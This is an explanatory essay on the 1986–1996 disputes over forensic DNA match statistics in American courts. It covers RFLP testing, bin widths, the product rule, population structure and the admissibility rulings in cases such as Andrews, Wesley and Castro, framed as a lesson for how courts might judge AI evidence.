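# What the disputes over DNA statistics show about courts judging the reliability of AI

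## How DNA evidence works and what a court decides about it

DNA profiling compares biological samples, such as blood or semen, by measuring stretches of DNA that differ from person to person. It entered American criminal courts in 1986. For roughly the next ten years, lawyers, geneticists and two national scientific panels argued over whether forensic laboratories were doing it properly and how rare a matching profile was. Few judges or jurors could check the answers themselves, and the same is true when someone offers an AI system's output as evidence.

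Human DNA has about three billion chemical letters, and any two people share about 99.9% of them. Kaye (2025) explains in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, written for judges, that the remaining 0.1% still leaves more than three million places where people can differ. A place on the DNA is called a locus, and the forms found there are called alleles. Each person carries two alleles per locus, one from each parent. The important loci in the early cases were VNTRs (variable number tandem repeats), where a short sequence repeats many times. The number of repeats varies from person to person, and so does the length of the whole stretch, which a laboratory can measure.

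In the mid-1980s Alec Jeffreys, a geneticist at the University of Leicester, discovered that DNA could identify people while he was looking for better markers for inherited disease. He tested the DNA of a laboratory technician and her parents, and each of them had an individual pattern that looked like a blurred bar code. In the interview *The Eureka Moment*, he recalls that about a third of the audience at a departmental seminar laughed when he suggested such patterns might catch rapists. By January 1990, courts in 38 states and the US military had admitted DNA evidence in at least 185 cases, according to a government count cited in *The DNA Story* (Giannelli, 1997).

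### From a stain to a number

From 1987, laboratories profiled DNA in three steps: making the profile, deciding whether two profiles matched, and estimating how rare the matching profile was. Thompson (1993) gives the fullest account from the period in *Evaluating the Admissibility of New Genetic Identification Tests*. He sides mostly with the laboratories' critics, but Kaye describes the laboratory work in much the same way.

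To make a profile, the analyst extracts the DNA and adds a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts the long molecule at particular sequences. The fragments go into one end of a slab of gel. DNA carries a negative charge, so an electric current pulls the fragments through the gel, and short ones travel faster than long ones. After a while they lie in order of length. The analyst transfers them in that order to a nylon membrane and adds a radioactive probe, a short piece of DNA that sticks only to fragments containing a particular VNTR. X-ray film laid on the membrane darkens wherever the probe has stuck. The dark bands are the profile, and the position of each band shows the length of a fragment. One probe normally produces two bands, or a single band if the person inherited the same length from both parents. Laboratories typically used three or four probes, so a full profile had six to eight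 bands. (Court opinions usually call all this RFLP testing, for restriction fragment length polymorphism.)

If two samples have DNA fragments of different lengths, they come from different people. If the lengths agree, the samples may come from one person, or from two people who happen to be alike at those loci. But two tests of the same person's DNA do not always put the bands in exactly the same place, so a laboratory needs a rule, called a match window, for how far apart two measured lengths may be and still count as the same. The FBI allowed a margin of 2.5% on either side of each measurement and called a match if the margins overlapped. For example, two fragments measured at 1,000 and 1,050 base pairs (a base pair is one DNA letter and its partner) have margins of 975 to 1,025 and about 1,024 to 1,076. These overlap, so the fragments match, although they differ by 5%. Lifecodes, one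 of the two commercial laboratories in the field, allowed a difference of only 1.8%, but sometimes made exceptions.

Someone also has to decide which marks on the film are bands. Old DNA leaves faint bands, and films pick up stray dark spots that look like bands. Thompson reproduces a proficiency test in which the other commercial laboratory, Cellmark, compared a fairly fresh bloodstain with a five-year-old one from the same person and at first reported that they did not match. Most laboratories used imaging software to locate the bands, but the analyst could override it. In an Arizona case, *State v. Despain*, the judge ordered the FBI to rerun the measurement without the analyst's corrections. According to the defence expert, the computer placed several bands differently, and the FBI would have reported that the samples did not match if it had used the computer's measurements. Whichever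 was right, the result depended on one person's reading of a film, and critics complained that this person knew which sample was the suspect's. The laboratories' defenders answered that most films were clear, and that any expert who doubted a reading could examine the film.

A DNA match means little to a jury without an estimate of how many other people would also match. The analyst looks up how common each band is in a reference population and multiplies the frequencies. The product, called the random match probability, is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random from that population has the same profile. Early press reports put this probability at around one in thirty billion, when the world population was about five billion.

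### Why casework is harder than research

Geneticists had used RFLP analysis since the early 1980s to track disease genes. They usually had plenty of fresh material and could repeat an unclear test, and their conclusions often rested on many samples, so one misreading had little effect. A crime stain, however, may hold only enough DNA for one test. It may also be old, dirty or a mixture of several people's DNA. A swab in a rape case, for example, can carry traces of the victim, the attacker and another sexual partner. The analyst then has to work out which bands belong to whom and which are laboratory artefacts. In a family study, every band in a child should appear in one parent or the other, so a misread band tends to stand out, but there is no such check for a stain from an unknown person. Doctors diagnosing an inherited disease also never have to say how rare a whole profile is, so forensic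 laboratories had to develop their own methods for that.

Laboratories brought DNA typing into court quickly. Thompson reports a suggestion that Lifecodes and Cellmark were competing to get their tests admitted first, because the winner could hope to sell its materials to crime laboratories across the country. Results from one company's test could not be compared with results from the other's. In January 1988 the FBI published a list of the steps a laboratory should complete before using DNA typing on real evidence, but it began taking cases later that year without having completed them.

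At first, even good scientists assumed that a technique so well established in research would also work in court. Barry Scheck, a defence lawyer in the 1989 New York murder case *People v. Castro*, recalls this in *The Innocence Project at Twenty*, an interview with Gitschier, and says that a future Nobel laureate testified for the prosecution. When the defence examined the films, Scheck recalls, it found that Lifecodes was calling bands a match when they lay six standard deviations apart, far outside the ordinary scatter of repeated measurements. Scheck was an advocate in the case, but two of the prosecution's own experts came to agree that the data could not support the match.

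### What the judge decides

In an American jury trial, the jury decides what happened, based on the evidence the judge allows it to hear. When one side offers expert evidence and the other objects, the judge may hold an admissibility hearing, usually before the trial, at which the experts testify and are cross-examined. The party offering the evidence, usually the prosecution in a DNA case, must show that it meets the test for admission. In federal court, the party must show that this is more likely than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction. If nobody objects, the judge need not make any finding, and in the first DNA cases hardly anyone objected.

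Thompson gives the usual reasons for screening scientific evidence before a jury hears it. Jurors may be overawed by science and trust a weak test too much. Cross-examination can expose the weakness, but it is slow and confusing, and the defence may be unable to find an expert who knows a new technique.

For most of the twentieth century, courts screened scientific evidence with the Frye test. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of an early lie-detector test because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. Under this rule the judge does not have to understand the science. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a guide for federal judges, likens the task to counting heads. The result depends, though, on which scientists are counted and what they are asked. Nearly all molecular biologists accepted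 RFLP analysis, while population geneticists disagreed about the rarity estimates built on it. Some states used a looser test, under which the judge admitted new science if it seemed likely to help the jury more than mislead it. Thompson found that courts scrutinized DNA evidence most closely, and excluded it most often, in the states that followed Frye.

The Supreme Court changed the federal test in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects, and the trial judge had excluded their experts because the experts' methods lacked general acceptance. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the sole test. Judges must decide for themselves whether the method is reliable, and the Court offered five factors to help them. The examples from DNA in brackets are additions:

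1. whether anyone has tested the technique, or could test it (by a validation study, say, on samples whose source is known);
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential rate of error (such as how often a laboratory's mistakes produce a match between samples from different people, a false positive);
4. whether standards and controls govern its use (a match window that the analyst may not stretch would be one);
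5. how widely scientists in the field accept it, which is the old Frye test reduced to one factor among several.

No single factor is decisive, and judges may consider others. Thompson wrote within months of the ruling that the two sides in DNA cases disagreed about all five factors. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting from this part of the decision, complained that it required judges to become "amateur scientists".

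*Daubert* is an interpretation of Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which rulemakers have since amended to spell the duty out. Under the current text in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the party offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
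- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The last two requirements distinguish whether a method is sound from whether it was applied carefully, a distinction the judge in *Castro* had already drawn without relying on the rule. But *Daubert* binds only the federal courts, and most murder and rape trials take place in state courts. New Mexico's supreme court adopted the *Daubert* approach within months. California still applies general acceptance, according to ALFA International's *Daubert Standard*, a compendium of state practice.

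Once a judge rules that evidence is admissible, the jury decides its weight, or how much it proves, after hearing cross-examination and any opposing expert. For example, according to the committee notes printed with the rule in the U.S. Code, if an expert has a sufficient basis for an opinion but has not read every study on the subject, the gap affects only the opinion's weight. The notes also describe reliability as a lower standard than correctness, so two experts who contradict each other can both testify.

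Courts have long had trouble separating questions of admissibility from questions of weight. In *Daubert*, the Court called cross-examination the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence", and many judges took this as permission to leave thin data or a misapplied method to the jury. Daniel Capra, reporter to the federal committee on evidence rules, recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) how the committee came to correct them. The process began in 2016 with a telephone call from Eric Lander, who was working on a White House advisory council's review of forensic science. Lander was the geneticist to whom the *Castro* defence had shown Lifecodes' data almost thirty years before. The amendment added the words "more likely than not" to the rule. In its note, the committee warns forensic experts against claiming complete certainty for subjective methods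 and advises judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible. This distinction matters greatly to a defendant because once a judge treats a flaw as a question of weight, the jury hears the number, and the defence has to find an expert who can persuade the jurors not to rely on it.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Nobody disputed the underlying biology, as both Thompson and the critics said. Even Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl, population geneticists who attacked the laboratories' statistics in 1991, thought that DNA typing, if properly done, might be the greatest advance in forensics since fingerprinting. The dispute was over forensic procedure: the laboratories' standards and controls, their rules for declaring a match and, above all, their estimates of rarity. By Kaye's chronology, the attacks on laboratory work came first and led some judges to reject particular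 tests. The attack on the statistics went further, because a doubt about the multiplication affects every match that any laboratory reports, not just the one case in which a stain was badly handled. It persuaded the supreme courts of several states that general acceptance was lacking.

The main events ran as follows:

- 1985: Jeffreys and his colleagues publish the first DNA "fingerprints".
- 1987: Lifecodes and Cellmark offer DNA profiling commercially in the United States.
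- 1988: The FBI laboratory begins accepting DNA casework.
- 1989: The judge in *People v. Castro* excludes Lifecodes' match.
- 1991: In *United States v. Yee*, a federal court in Ohio admits the FBI's DNA evidence over the objections of defence geneticists.
- December 1991: *Science* prints Lewontin and Hartl's critique alongside a reply by the geneticists Ranajit Chakraborty and Kenneth Kidd.
- April 1992: A National Research Council panel endorses DNA typing in principle and proposes a more cautious calculation.
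- June 1993: The Supreme Court decides *Daubert*.
- October 1994: Lander and the FBI's Bruce Budowle, until then on opposite sides, declare the dispute over in *Nature*.
- 1996: A second National Research Council panel finds the usual calculation generally sound, with adjustments.

A second technique, PCR (polymerase chain reaction), copies a small stretch of DNA millions of times, so it works on much smaller and older stains. A private laboratory first used it on forensic evidence in 1986, before Lifecodes and Cellmark had opened for business. Giannelli notes that laboratories kept introducing newer tests while courts were still deciding cases about the older ones. PCR-based methods eventually replaced the VNTR tests, and the FBI's national DNA index no longer searches the old profiles.

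## How the match statistic was calculated and where it could go wrong

The most direct way to find out how rare a DNA profile is would be to profile, say, 1,000 people and count how many match the crime stain. Kaye (1993), in *DNA Evidence*, thought that courts should normally admit such a count, but it uses little of what the test measured. If nobody matched, the laboratory would report zero matches in 1,000 whether it had compared one locus or twenty, although a chance match at twenty is far less likely. Laboratories therefore multiplied the frequencies of the separate bands, a calculation known as the product rule.

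### A worked example

Suppose that a suspect's profile matches a crime stain at four loci, with two bands at each.

For each band, the analyst counts the bands in a database that fall within a range of similar lengths, called a bin. According to Thompson, Lifecodes centred a new bin on each band, so for a band of 1,000 base pairs it counted everything from 982 to 1,018. The FBI mostly used a fixed set of 31 bins, and the same band went into the fifth, which ran from 964 to 1,077. Say the database holds 250 people and therefore 500 alleles at this locus. If 15 alleles fall in the bin for the first band and 25 in the bin for the second, the two allele frequencies are p = 15/500 = 0.03 and q = 25/500 = 0.05.

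Next, the analyst estimates how many people have both bands. A child can get the first allele from the mother and the second from the father, or the other way round, so the frequency of the pair is

2pq = 2 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.003,

or 3 people in 1,000. (Rolling an eleven with two dice involves the same factor of two, since either die can show the five.)

The last step is to multiply across the loci. If the other three happen to have the same frequencies, the result is

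0.003 × 0.003 × 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.000000000081,

or about 1 in 12 billion. Real cases produced even smaller numbers. In *Martinez v. State*, a Florida case, a Lifecodes witness put the figure at 1 in 234 billion and testified that the pattern was unique on the planet.

A locus with a single band needs a different formula. If the person inherited the same allele from both parents, the frequency is p², which is 0.0025 for an allele at 5%. But a second band may have run off the end of the gel, or may lie so close to the first that the two look like one. The FBI allowed for this by using 2p instead, which gives 0.10. This is forty times as high, so any error favours the defendant.

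The calculation behind the figure of 1 in 12 billion multiplies eight allele frequencies together, so errors in the same direction compound, while errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If every allele were twice as common as the laboratory thought, the profile would be 2⁸ = 256 times as common, or about 1 in 48 million. This is why experts could argue so hard about seemingly small differences in allele frequencies.

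Analysts still use the same multiplication. *Evaluating DNA Mixtures with Contributors from Different Populations Using Probabilistic Genotyping* describes the model that users of current DNA software commonly choose. The model corrects for population structure, and it becomes the product rule when that correction is set to zero and the loci are treated as independent.

### Counting with too narrow a bin

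The bin should be at least as wide as the match window. Otherwise the laboratory will count only some of the people it would declare to be matches.

Lander found this mistake in Lifecodes' work in *Castro*. The laboratory declared a match if two bands lay within three standard deviations of each other (a standard deviation measures how much repeated measurements scatter). But when it counted bands in the database, it included only those within two-thirds of a standard deviation. The match window was therefore 3 ÷ ⅔ = 4.5 times as wide as the bin, and if bands are spread fairly evenly over that range, each allele frequency was too low by the same factor. Multiplying the frequencies of six alleles, two at each of three loci, compounds the error to 4.5⁶, or about 8,300, which Lander gave as roughly 8,000. He compared the method to catching a butterfly with a ten-foot net, then using a six-inch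 net to show how hard it was to catch. *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge to Credibility*, in The Scientist, reported the odds against a coincidence as 100 million to one. Dividing by 8,300 leaves about 12,000 to one. Lifecodes gave up the practice after the case.

The FBI did something similar in some cases, counting within 2.5% while declaring matches within 5%. That is a factor of two for each allele, or 256 over four loci. Bruce Weir, a statistician who defended the product rule, told Thompson in 1993 that the FBI had recognized the problem and doubled its bins. The FBI's older fixed bins were less open to this objection. Kaye points out that they were generally wider than the match window, and that the FBI put a band near a boundary into the fuller of the two bins, which tended to make allele frequencies too high. Defence experts replied that some bins were hardly wider than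 the window. The fifth, for example, spans 113 base pairs, while the match window for a band of 1,000 base pairs spans about 100.

Even a bin as wide as the match window may be too narrow. In casework, one analyst usually runs all the samples on one gel. The samples in a database were run on many gels, often by different analysts, so their measured lengths scatter more. Two bands that would match on the same gel may then measure too far apart to be counted as a match. In *People v. Axell*, a California case, a Cellmark expert testified that a bin wide enough to allow for this would change the laboratory's estimate from 1 in 6 billion to 1 in 3 or 4 million. Cellmark later adopted wider bins, but the other laboratories had not done so when Thompson wrote.

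Nobody needed a theory of human populations to find or fix these errors. It was enough to know both widths and do the division.

### Small databases

The estimated frequencies also depend on who is in the database. If an allele appears once in a sample of 500, its true frequency may well be 1 in 500, but it could also be a more common allele that the sample underrepresents by chance. Lander calculated that, at 99% confidence, the true frequency could be nearly 7 in 500. If all six alleles at three loci were underestimated by that much, the profile would be about 7⁶, or 118,000, times as common as the laboratory had estimated.

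That is the extreme case, because an allele seen only once gives the least information. In the worked example, the laboratory saw one allele 15 times and the other 25 times. The 99% limits for those counts are about 5.3% and 7.8%. Using these limits throughout instead of 3% and 5% changes the result from 1 in 12 billion to about 1 in 210 million.

Lander suggested using the upper limit for every allele, given the standard of proof in a criminal trial. Weir preferred to multiply the frequencies first and then put a margin of error around the result for the whole profile. His method usually gives a smaller adjustment, since chance is unlikely to have made every allele look rarer than it is. Some forensic scientists thought no correction was necessary because their bins already overstated the frequencies.

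Witnesses often told courts that a database of a few hundred samples was enough, and Kenneth Kidd once testified that 100 people could be enough. Kaye objects that no particular size makes a database reliable. A small one can give a valid estimate, but the expert should say how much that estimate might vary between samples of that size.

Another objection was that the laboratories used convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to reach. The FBI and Cellmark used blood banks, and Lifecodes used its own paternity cases. Courts mostly accepted these samples because experts thought that being a blood donor had nothing to do with one's VNTRs, and Kaye cites some research in support. But blood banks in one region may have few donors from an ethnic group that lives elsewhere, so the objection is connected to the larger dispute over population structure.

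### Multiplying features that go together

Multiplying the frequencies of several features gives the frequency of the combination only if the features are independent. The 1992 National Research Council panel illustrated this with an imaginary survey in which one European in ten is blond, one in ten is blue-eyed and one in ten is fair-skinned. Multiplying gives 1 in 1,000 for people with all three traits. But the traits tend to occur together in Nordic people, so the true proportion is much higher, especially in Scandinavia.

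The DNA calculation depends on two kinds of independence. The formula 2pq requires the allele a person inherits from one parent to be independent of the allele from the other, a condition geneticists call Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium. Multiplying across loci requires the pair of alleles at one locus to be independent of the pairs at the others, which is called linkage equilibrium.

Population structure can invalidate both. If an allele is common in a group whose members tend to marry each other, a child who inherits it from one parent is more likely than average to inherit it from the other. Alleles at different loci can also be correlated. Someone who has one allele that is common among Puerto Ricans, to use Lander's example, is more likely to have Puerto Rican ancestors and so to have another such allele at a different locus. Some prosecution experts testified that loci on different chromosomes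 must be independent because chromosomes pass separately from parent to child, but this ensures independence only within a family.

FBI witnesses also argued that mating must be random with respect to VNTRs, because nobody knows a partner's VNTRs. Richard Lewontin replied in court that although people do not choose partners by VNTR, many choose partners of similar ancestry, and VNTRs may vary with ancestry. As Kaye says, the FBI's argument is good evidence of equilibrium within each subgroup, but not in the population as a whole.

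Population structure causes error in the match statistic only if people marry within groups and those groups have different allele frequencies. *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (National Research Council, 1996) gives the example of Oregon and Florida. Oregonians rarely marry Floridians, but if both states have the same allele frequencies as the rest of the country, they also have the same genotype proportions, and no error results. Few people doubted that Americans often married within their ethnic group. The dispute was about how much allele frequencies differed between those groups.

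### Why the databases could not settle it

Thompson, adapting a classification of Lander's, divides the experts into three schools. The theoretical school thought that significant departures from independence were so implausible, outside a few inbred communities such as the Amish, that there was no need to look for them. The statistical school, which included Weir, Chakraborty and Kidd, thought it was necessary to look, but that tests on the existing databases were enough. The empirical school, which included Lewontin, Hartl and Lander, wanted laboratories to sample particular ethnic groups.

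In the earliest cases, prosecution experts relied mainly on theory. Defence experts then obtained some of the databases and tested them. The usual test was to count homozygotes, people who have inherited the same allele twice. Marriage within subgroups produces more of them than random mating would, so an excess suggests population structure. In *Castro*, Lander found 17% homozygotes at one locus and 13% at another in Lifecodes' Hispanic sample, when he expected 4% at each.

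However, the test cannot distinguish a true homozygote from someone whose second band is missing or hidden, the problem that had led the FBI to use 2p. *Lecture 2*, a set of University of Washington teaching notes, says such misread bands probably explain Lander's figures. Bernard Devlin and colleagues argued in 1990 that the excess in forensic databases disappeared after correction for the measurement problems. Lander and others disputed the correction, but critics gradually stopped claiming that the databases proved structure and argued instead that the tests were too weak to rule it out.

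A made-up example shows how weak these tests can be. Suppose a locus has twenty alleles, each with a frequency of 5% in most of the population. However, 5% of the population belong to a subgroup that marries within itself, and in this subgroup ten of the alleles have a frequency of 10% each and the other ten do not occur. A database of 500 people would contain about 25 homozygotes if the whole population mated at random, and about 26 with the subgroup. Chance can easily move the count by five either way, so the test is very unlikely to detect the subgroup.

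Suppose a member of this subgroup has two of its common alleles at each of four such loci. Applying the product rule to the database frequencies gives a profile frequency of about 1 in 1.1 billion. Within the subgroup, 1 person in 6 million has the profile, so it is over 170 times as common there as the laboratory would report. The structure is barely detectable in the database, but it matters a great deal if the other possible suspects come from the subgroup.

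The statistical school had better evidence than homozygote counts. It came from comparing everyone in a database with everyone else to see how often different people matched. George Herrin did this for databases from eight crime laboratories in the southeastern United States, making 377,146 comparisons, the number of possible pairs among 869 people. With a match window of 5%, no combination of three probes produced more than 3 matches, or about 1 in 126,000 comparisons. With a 10% window, which may be fairer for samples run on different gels, the worst combination produced 83 matches, or about 1 in 4,500. Thompson acknowledges that studies of this kind did not find significantly more matches than independence would predict, and calls this an important indication that structure was absent, at least among the people in the databases.

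This is good evidence against large, widespread departures from independence. But a few hundred thousand comparisons are too few to directly test a figure of 1 in 12 billion. They can test the multiplication across two or three loci, but extending it to more loci is extrapolation. They also provide little evidence about groups with few or no members in the database. The FBI pointed out that allele frequencies were similar in samples from Texas and Florida. Lander replied that blond hair, blue eyes and fair skin are also about equally common in both states, and that this does not make them independent. Two mixed populations can look similar overall even when the groups within each one differ.

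### The exchange in *Science*

Lewontin and Hartl (1991), in *Population Genetics in Forensic DNA Typing*, argued that the product rule could become scientifically valid only after geneticists had extensively sampled many ethnic groups, as they had already done for blood groups. Until then, Lewontin and Hartl considered the laboratories' method "unjustified and generally unreliable". In their view, categories such as "Caucasian" lumped together the descendants of populations that differed genetically and had not yet fully mixed in America. They wrote that data from older genetic markers showed more variation among groups such as the Irish, Italians, Slavs and Swedes than, on average, between Europeans, Asians, Africans and other major races. If so, a separate database for each race did not account for the genetic differences within it.

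Their most striking VNTR data came from Kidd's own samples of two Brazilian peoples, the Karitiana and the Surui, who live 420 kilometres apart. At one locus, all of the more than fifty Karitiana sampled had the same allele. Some three-locus profiles were over 500 times as common in one group as in the other. A three-locus profile has six alleles, so an average difference of a little under threefold per allele is enough to produce a 500-fold difference.

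Chakraborty and Kidd (1991), in *Utility of DNA Typing in Forensic Work*, replied in the same issue that a court needs a valid estimate of a profile's frequency, not the exact figure their critics were asking for, and that an estimate that errs in the defendant's favour is acceptable. They held that the existing data were good enough to make such estimates for the larger American racial groups, and that excluding DNA evidence would make it much harder to convict the guilty.

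This seems to me the strongest part of their case, and Kaye makes a similar point.

No real population satisfies the independence assumptions exactly, he writes, so the useful question is how much error they introduce. Weir had calculated four-locus frequencies using Black, Caucasian and Hispanic databases in turn. The results usually differed by less than a factor of ten and rarely by more than a factor of a hundred, because an allele that was rarer in one database tended to be offset by another that was more common there.

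That is less reassuring if ethnic groups within a race differ more than the races do, as Lewontin and Hartl first claimed, because the error from ignoring those groups could then be larger than Weir's figures. In 1993, they wrote that there was "approximately as much" variation among ethnic groups within races as among races, which Kaye takes as an admission that they had overstated the original claim. If the weaker claim is right, Weir's comparison gives a rough idea of the likely error, which would seldom turn a rare profile into a common one.

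Chakraborty and Kidd had a weaker case on the Karitiana. They wrote that no two of the people sampled had identical VNTR profiles, despite the inbreeding. Laurence Mueller, a defence expert, reanalysed the data and found that over 20% of the sample matched somebody else on four or more probes. Two pairs matched on seven, although one of those matches was apparently due to a mix-up of samples in the laboratory. Thompson reports this as a critic of the laboratories, but a match on seven probes contradicts the published statement. It is less clear whether the findings apply to Chicago or New York. The Karitiana show how large the differences can get in a small, isolated people, but most American suspects do not come from such a group.

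### Which population matters

The size of the error also depends on who else could have left the stain. Kaye imagines a rape at an interstate rest stop by a man the victim describes as Caucasian. If the suspect is innocent, there is no reason to think the real attacker shares his specific ancestry. The relevant figure is therefore how common the DNA profile is among all Caucasian men who might have been there, even if the suspect comes from a small ethnic group.

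Ignoring population structure does not always hurt the defendant. Kaye gives an example with two alleles, where 80% of the population belong to a group with allele frequencies of 60% and 40%, and the rest to a group with frequencies of 20% and 80%. The overall frequencies are 52% and 48%, so the formula 2pq estimates that 49.9% of people have both alleles. The true figure is 44.8%, because marriage within the groups produces more people with two copies of the same allele. A laboratory using the overall frequencies would therefore make the profile look too common, which favours the defendant. *Forensic genetics through the lens of Lewontin*, a later review, also notes that it was unclear which side the product rule favoured.

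With more alleles, the error can go either way. In Kaye's simulations of randomly structured populations, about 60% of the estimates were too high, and the true frequency at a single locus was never as much as three times the estimate. Threefold errors at all four loci, however, would multiply to an 81-fold error. In the made-up example with twenty alleles, the profile is more common than estimated by a factor of over 170 within the subgroup and about nine in the population as a whole. Kaye's conclusion that structure matters much less in these cases seems right, although the estimate for a particular profile can still be off by a factor of ten.

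The objection is far stronger when most of the possible suspects belong to one subgroup. In *United States v. Two Bulls*, the government accused Matthew Two Bulls of raping a girl on the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota. The FBI used its Native American database to estimate the frequency of the matching profile at 1 in 177,000. According to a Vermont court that examined this database in another case, about half the people in it were Sioux from the northern Great Plains, and the others included Cherokee, Arapaho, Zuni and Menominee. But the men who might have left the semen were mainly Oglala Sioux, and finding out how common the profile was among them would have required a sample of Oglala Sioux.

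## How judges and expert witnesses handled the disagreement

Judges had to rule on DNA evidence before geneticists had settled these questions. Under the Frye test they had to follow the field's opinion, which they learned mainly from witnesses the lawyers had chosen. In most hearings before 1989, according to Thompson, the defence called no witnesses to challenge the tests.

### The first rulings

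In October 1988, a Florida court became the first appeal court to rule on DNA evidence in a criminal case. A jury had convicted Tommie Lee Andrews of breaking into a woman's house, raping her and cutting her with a blade. She could describe her attacker only as a strong Black man. Police found two of Andrews's fingerprints on a window screen, and Lifecodes reported that his DNA matched the semen.

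Three witnesses explained the DNA test for the prosecution. Alan Giusti had carried it out at Lifecodes, and Michael Baird managed the company's forensic testing. David Housman, an MIT geneticist, had visited the laboratory but had not watched this test. The defence called no expert, as Giannelli notes. In *Andrews v. State of Florida*, Judge Orfinger (1988) wrote for the court and rejected the Frye test as "nose counting" that could keep out reliable evidence. He asked instead whether the evidence was relevant and reliable, considering factors such as the literature on the technique and the standing of the witnesses. He thought the DNA evidence would have passed the Frye test too, which is unsurprising because nobody had testified against it.

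An opposing expert might at least have checked the arithmetic. The opinion gives the chance that another person would share the profile as 1 in 839,914,540 and also as 0.0000012%, which is about 1 in 83 million, so one of these figures is wrong by a factor of ten.

In *People v. Wesley*, heard in Albany, New York, from December 1987, the defence called Neville Colman, who directed a hospital blood laboratory. He testified that Lifecodes' quality controls were inadequate. Judge Joseph Harris pointed out that only 20 of Colman's 140 articles and abstracts had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and that Colman was neither a molecular biologist nor a population geneticist. The prosecution's witnesses included Kenneth Kidd and Richard Roberts, a molecular biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory with 98 peer-reviewed articles. Harris also mentioned that Roberts's director was James Watson,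 the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. He concluded that the facts, and experts with "superior qualifications", had refuted Colman on every point. But Harris had accepted Colman as an expert specifically on laboratory procedure, and the outcome of the next big case depended on that subject.

Harris also accepted that the test could not produce a false positive, except with identical twins. He reasoned that a technician's mistake at any step would leave the film blank. Thompson found similar testimony in cases from Maryland and Texas, and a New York appeal court repeated the claim in *Wesley* as late as 1992. By then laboratories had declared false matches in proficiency tests and in real cases. Lifecodes had once reported a perfect match between a defendant and the victim.

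Jonathan Koehler, who studied how jurors understand DNA evidence, thought the witnesses left human error out of their definition of a false positive. From the little data available, he estimated a false positive rate of 1% to 4%. If that estimate is even roughly right, the error rate matters far more than whether the chance of a coincidental match is 1 in 83 million or 1 in 840 million.

In *People v. Wesley* (1994), New York's highest court upheld the conviction and held that the DNA method had been generally accepted at the time of the trial. One concurring opinion disagreed that it had been, and upheld the conviction only because the other evidence was overwhelming. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, that opinion criticized the hearing judge for relying too heavily on witnesses with a commercial interest in the technology.

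Few critics came forward, partly because of the cost, as the Banbury Center (2017) notes. Another reason, in Thompson's account, is that many defence lawyers wanted a scientist who would dispute the theory of DNA testing, and there were none. The weak points were in the laboratories' procedures, which few academic scientists had ever seen.

### The hearing in *Castro*

In February 1987, Vilma Ponce, who was 20 and seven months pregnant, and her two-year-old daughter were stabbed to death in the Bronx. Detectives noticed what looked like blood on the watch of the suspect, Joseph Castro, who said the blood was his own. Lifecodes, a DNA testing company, reported that it was Ponce's.

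Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld took on the admissibility hearing after running a seminar on DNA evidence at Cardozo Law School. Scheck told the Academy of Achievement that they were suspicious because Lifecodes had not published peer-reviewed articles or done some of the basic validation. The complaint about publication is overstated, since the ruling cites several articles by Lifecodes' scientists. The complaint about validation was stronger, because the research behind the company's matching rule had used fresh, clean blood, not old stains.

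The hearing lasted twelve weeks and produced about 5,000 pages of transcript. Each side called five scientists. Roberts, Baird and Giusti, who had since moved to the FBI, testified again for the prosecution. The defence witnesses included Eric Lander and Howard Cooke, who had discovered one of the probes Lifecodes used.

In *People v. Castro*, Judge Gerald Sheindlin went through the laboratory work film by film. The worst problem was at the locus that Cooke's probe detects. Ponce's blood showed three bands there, and the blood on the watch showed five, three of which lined up with hers. If the other two were human DNA, the samples came from different people. Lifecodes attributed them to contamination by bacteria or by plasmids, the small rings of DNA in which laboratories grow their probes. But when it applied probes for bacterial and plasmid DNA, it found nothing at those two positions.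 It could have applied Cooke's probe again to see whether the bands came back, or exposed the film for longer than one night. It did neither, and by the time of the hearing nobody could repeat the test.

At another locus, both samples showed a single band in the same place. This might have been a true match, but the DNA on the watch had partly decayed, so a second, longer fragment could have been lost. A probe for a long fragment that everyone has would have shown whether DNA of that length had survived, but Lifecodes did not use one. It also tested whether the blood came from a man or a woman without running known male and female samples alongside it. Lander testified that no reputable laboratory would do this.

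The defence experts said the mistakes were biased against Castro. Thompson reports that they complained Lifecodes had counted faint bands that incriminated him while ignoring others that would have helped him.

Then, unusually, two of the prosecution's scientists, Roberts and the molecular biologist Carl Dobkin, met with two of the defence's scientists without the lawyers. The four issued a joint statement that the results "are not scientifically reliable enough" to support the match. The defence called Roberts and Dobkin back to the stand, where they testified that the results at Cooke's locus were inconclusive without further tests. Roberts had reviewed Lifecodes' written procedures for the prosecution in *Wesley*, but in *Castro* he had to judge what the laboratory had done with a particular stain.

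The scientists resolved their disagreement over the match by looking at the data together. By the end, both sides conceded that the match was inadmissible, so the judge did not have to choose between rival experts on that point.

### What the judge in *Castro* decided

Sheindlin asked whether a generally accepted theory supported DNA identification, whether generally accepted techniques could carry it out reliably, and whether the laboratory had used those techniques properly in this case. He treated only the first two questions as part of the Frye test, and answered yes to both.

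His reasoning on the second was odd. Lander and another defence expert, Lorraine Flaherty, had said that DNA identification would be reliable in about six months. The judge replied that the test must already be reliable, because they had not named any technique that still had to be invented. But a laboratory may need six months to start using techniques that other laboratories already have.

He ruled that Lifecodes had failed on the third question and therefore barred the evidence that the blood was Ponce's. He also criticized the company's population figures because it had counted bands in its database by a narrower rule than the one it used to declare matches.

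The judge did allow the prosecution to show that the blood was not Castro's. All the experts agreed on this, and the defence did not contest it, although it contradicted what Castro had told the detectives. When two samples have bands in clearly different places, nobody needs to estimate how rare a profile is. This is a good reason to trust exclusions more than matches, although Cellmark's mistake over the five-year-old bloodstain shows that a laboratory can get an exclusion wrong too.

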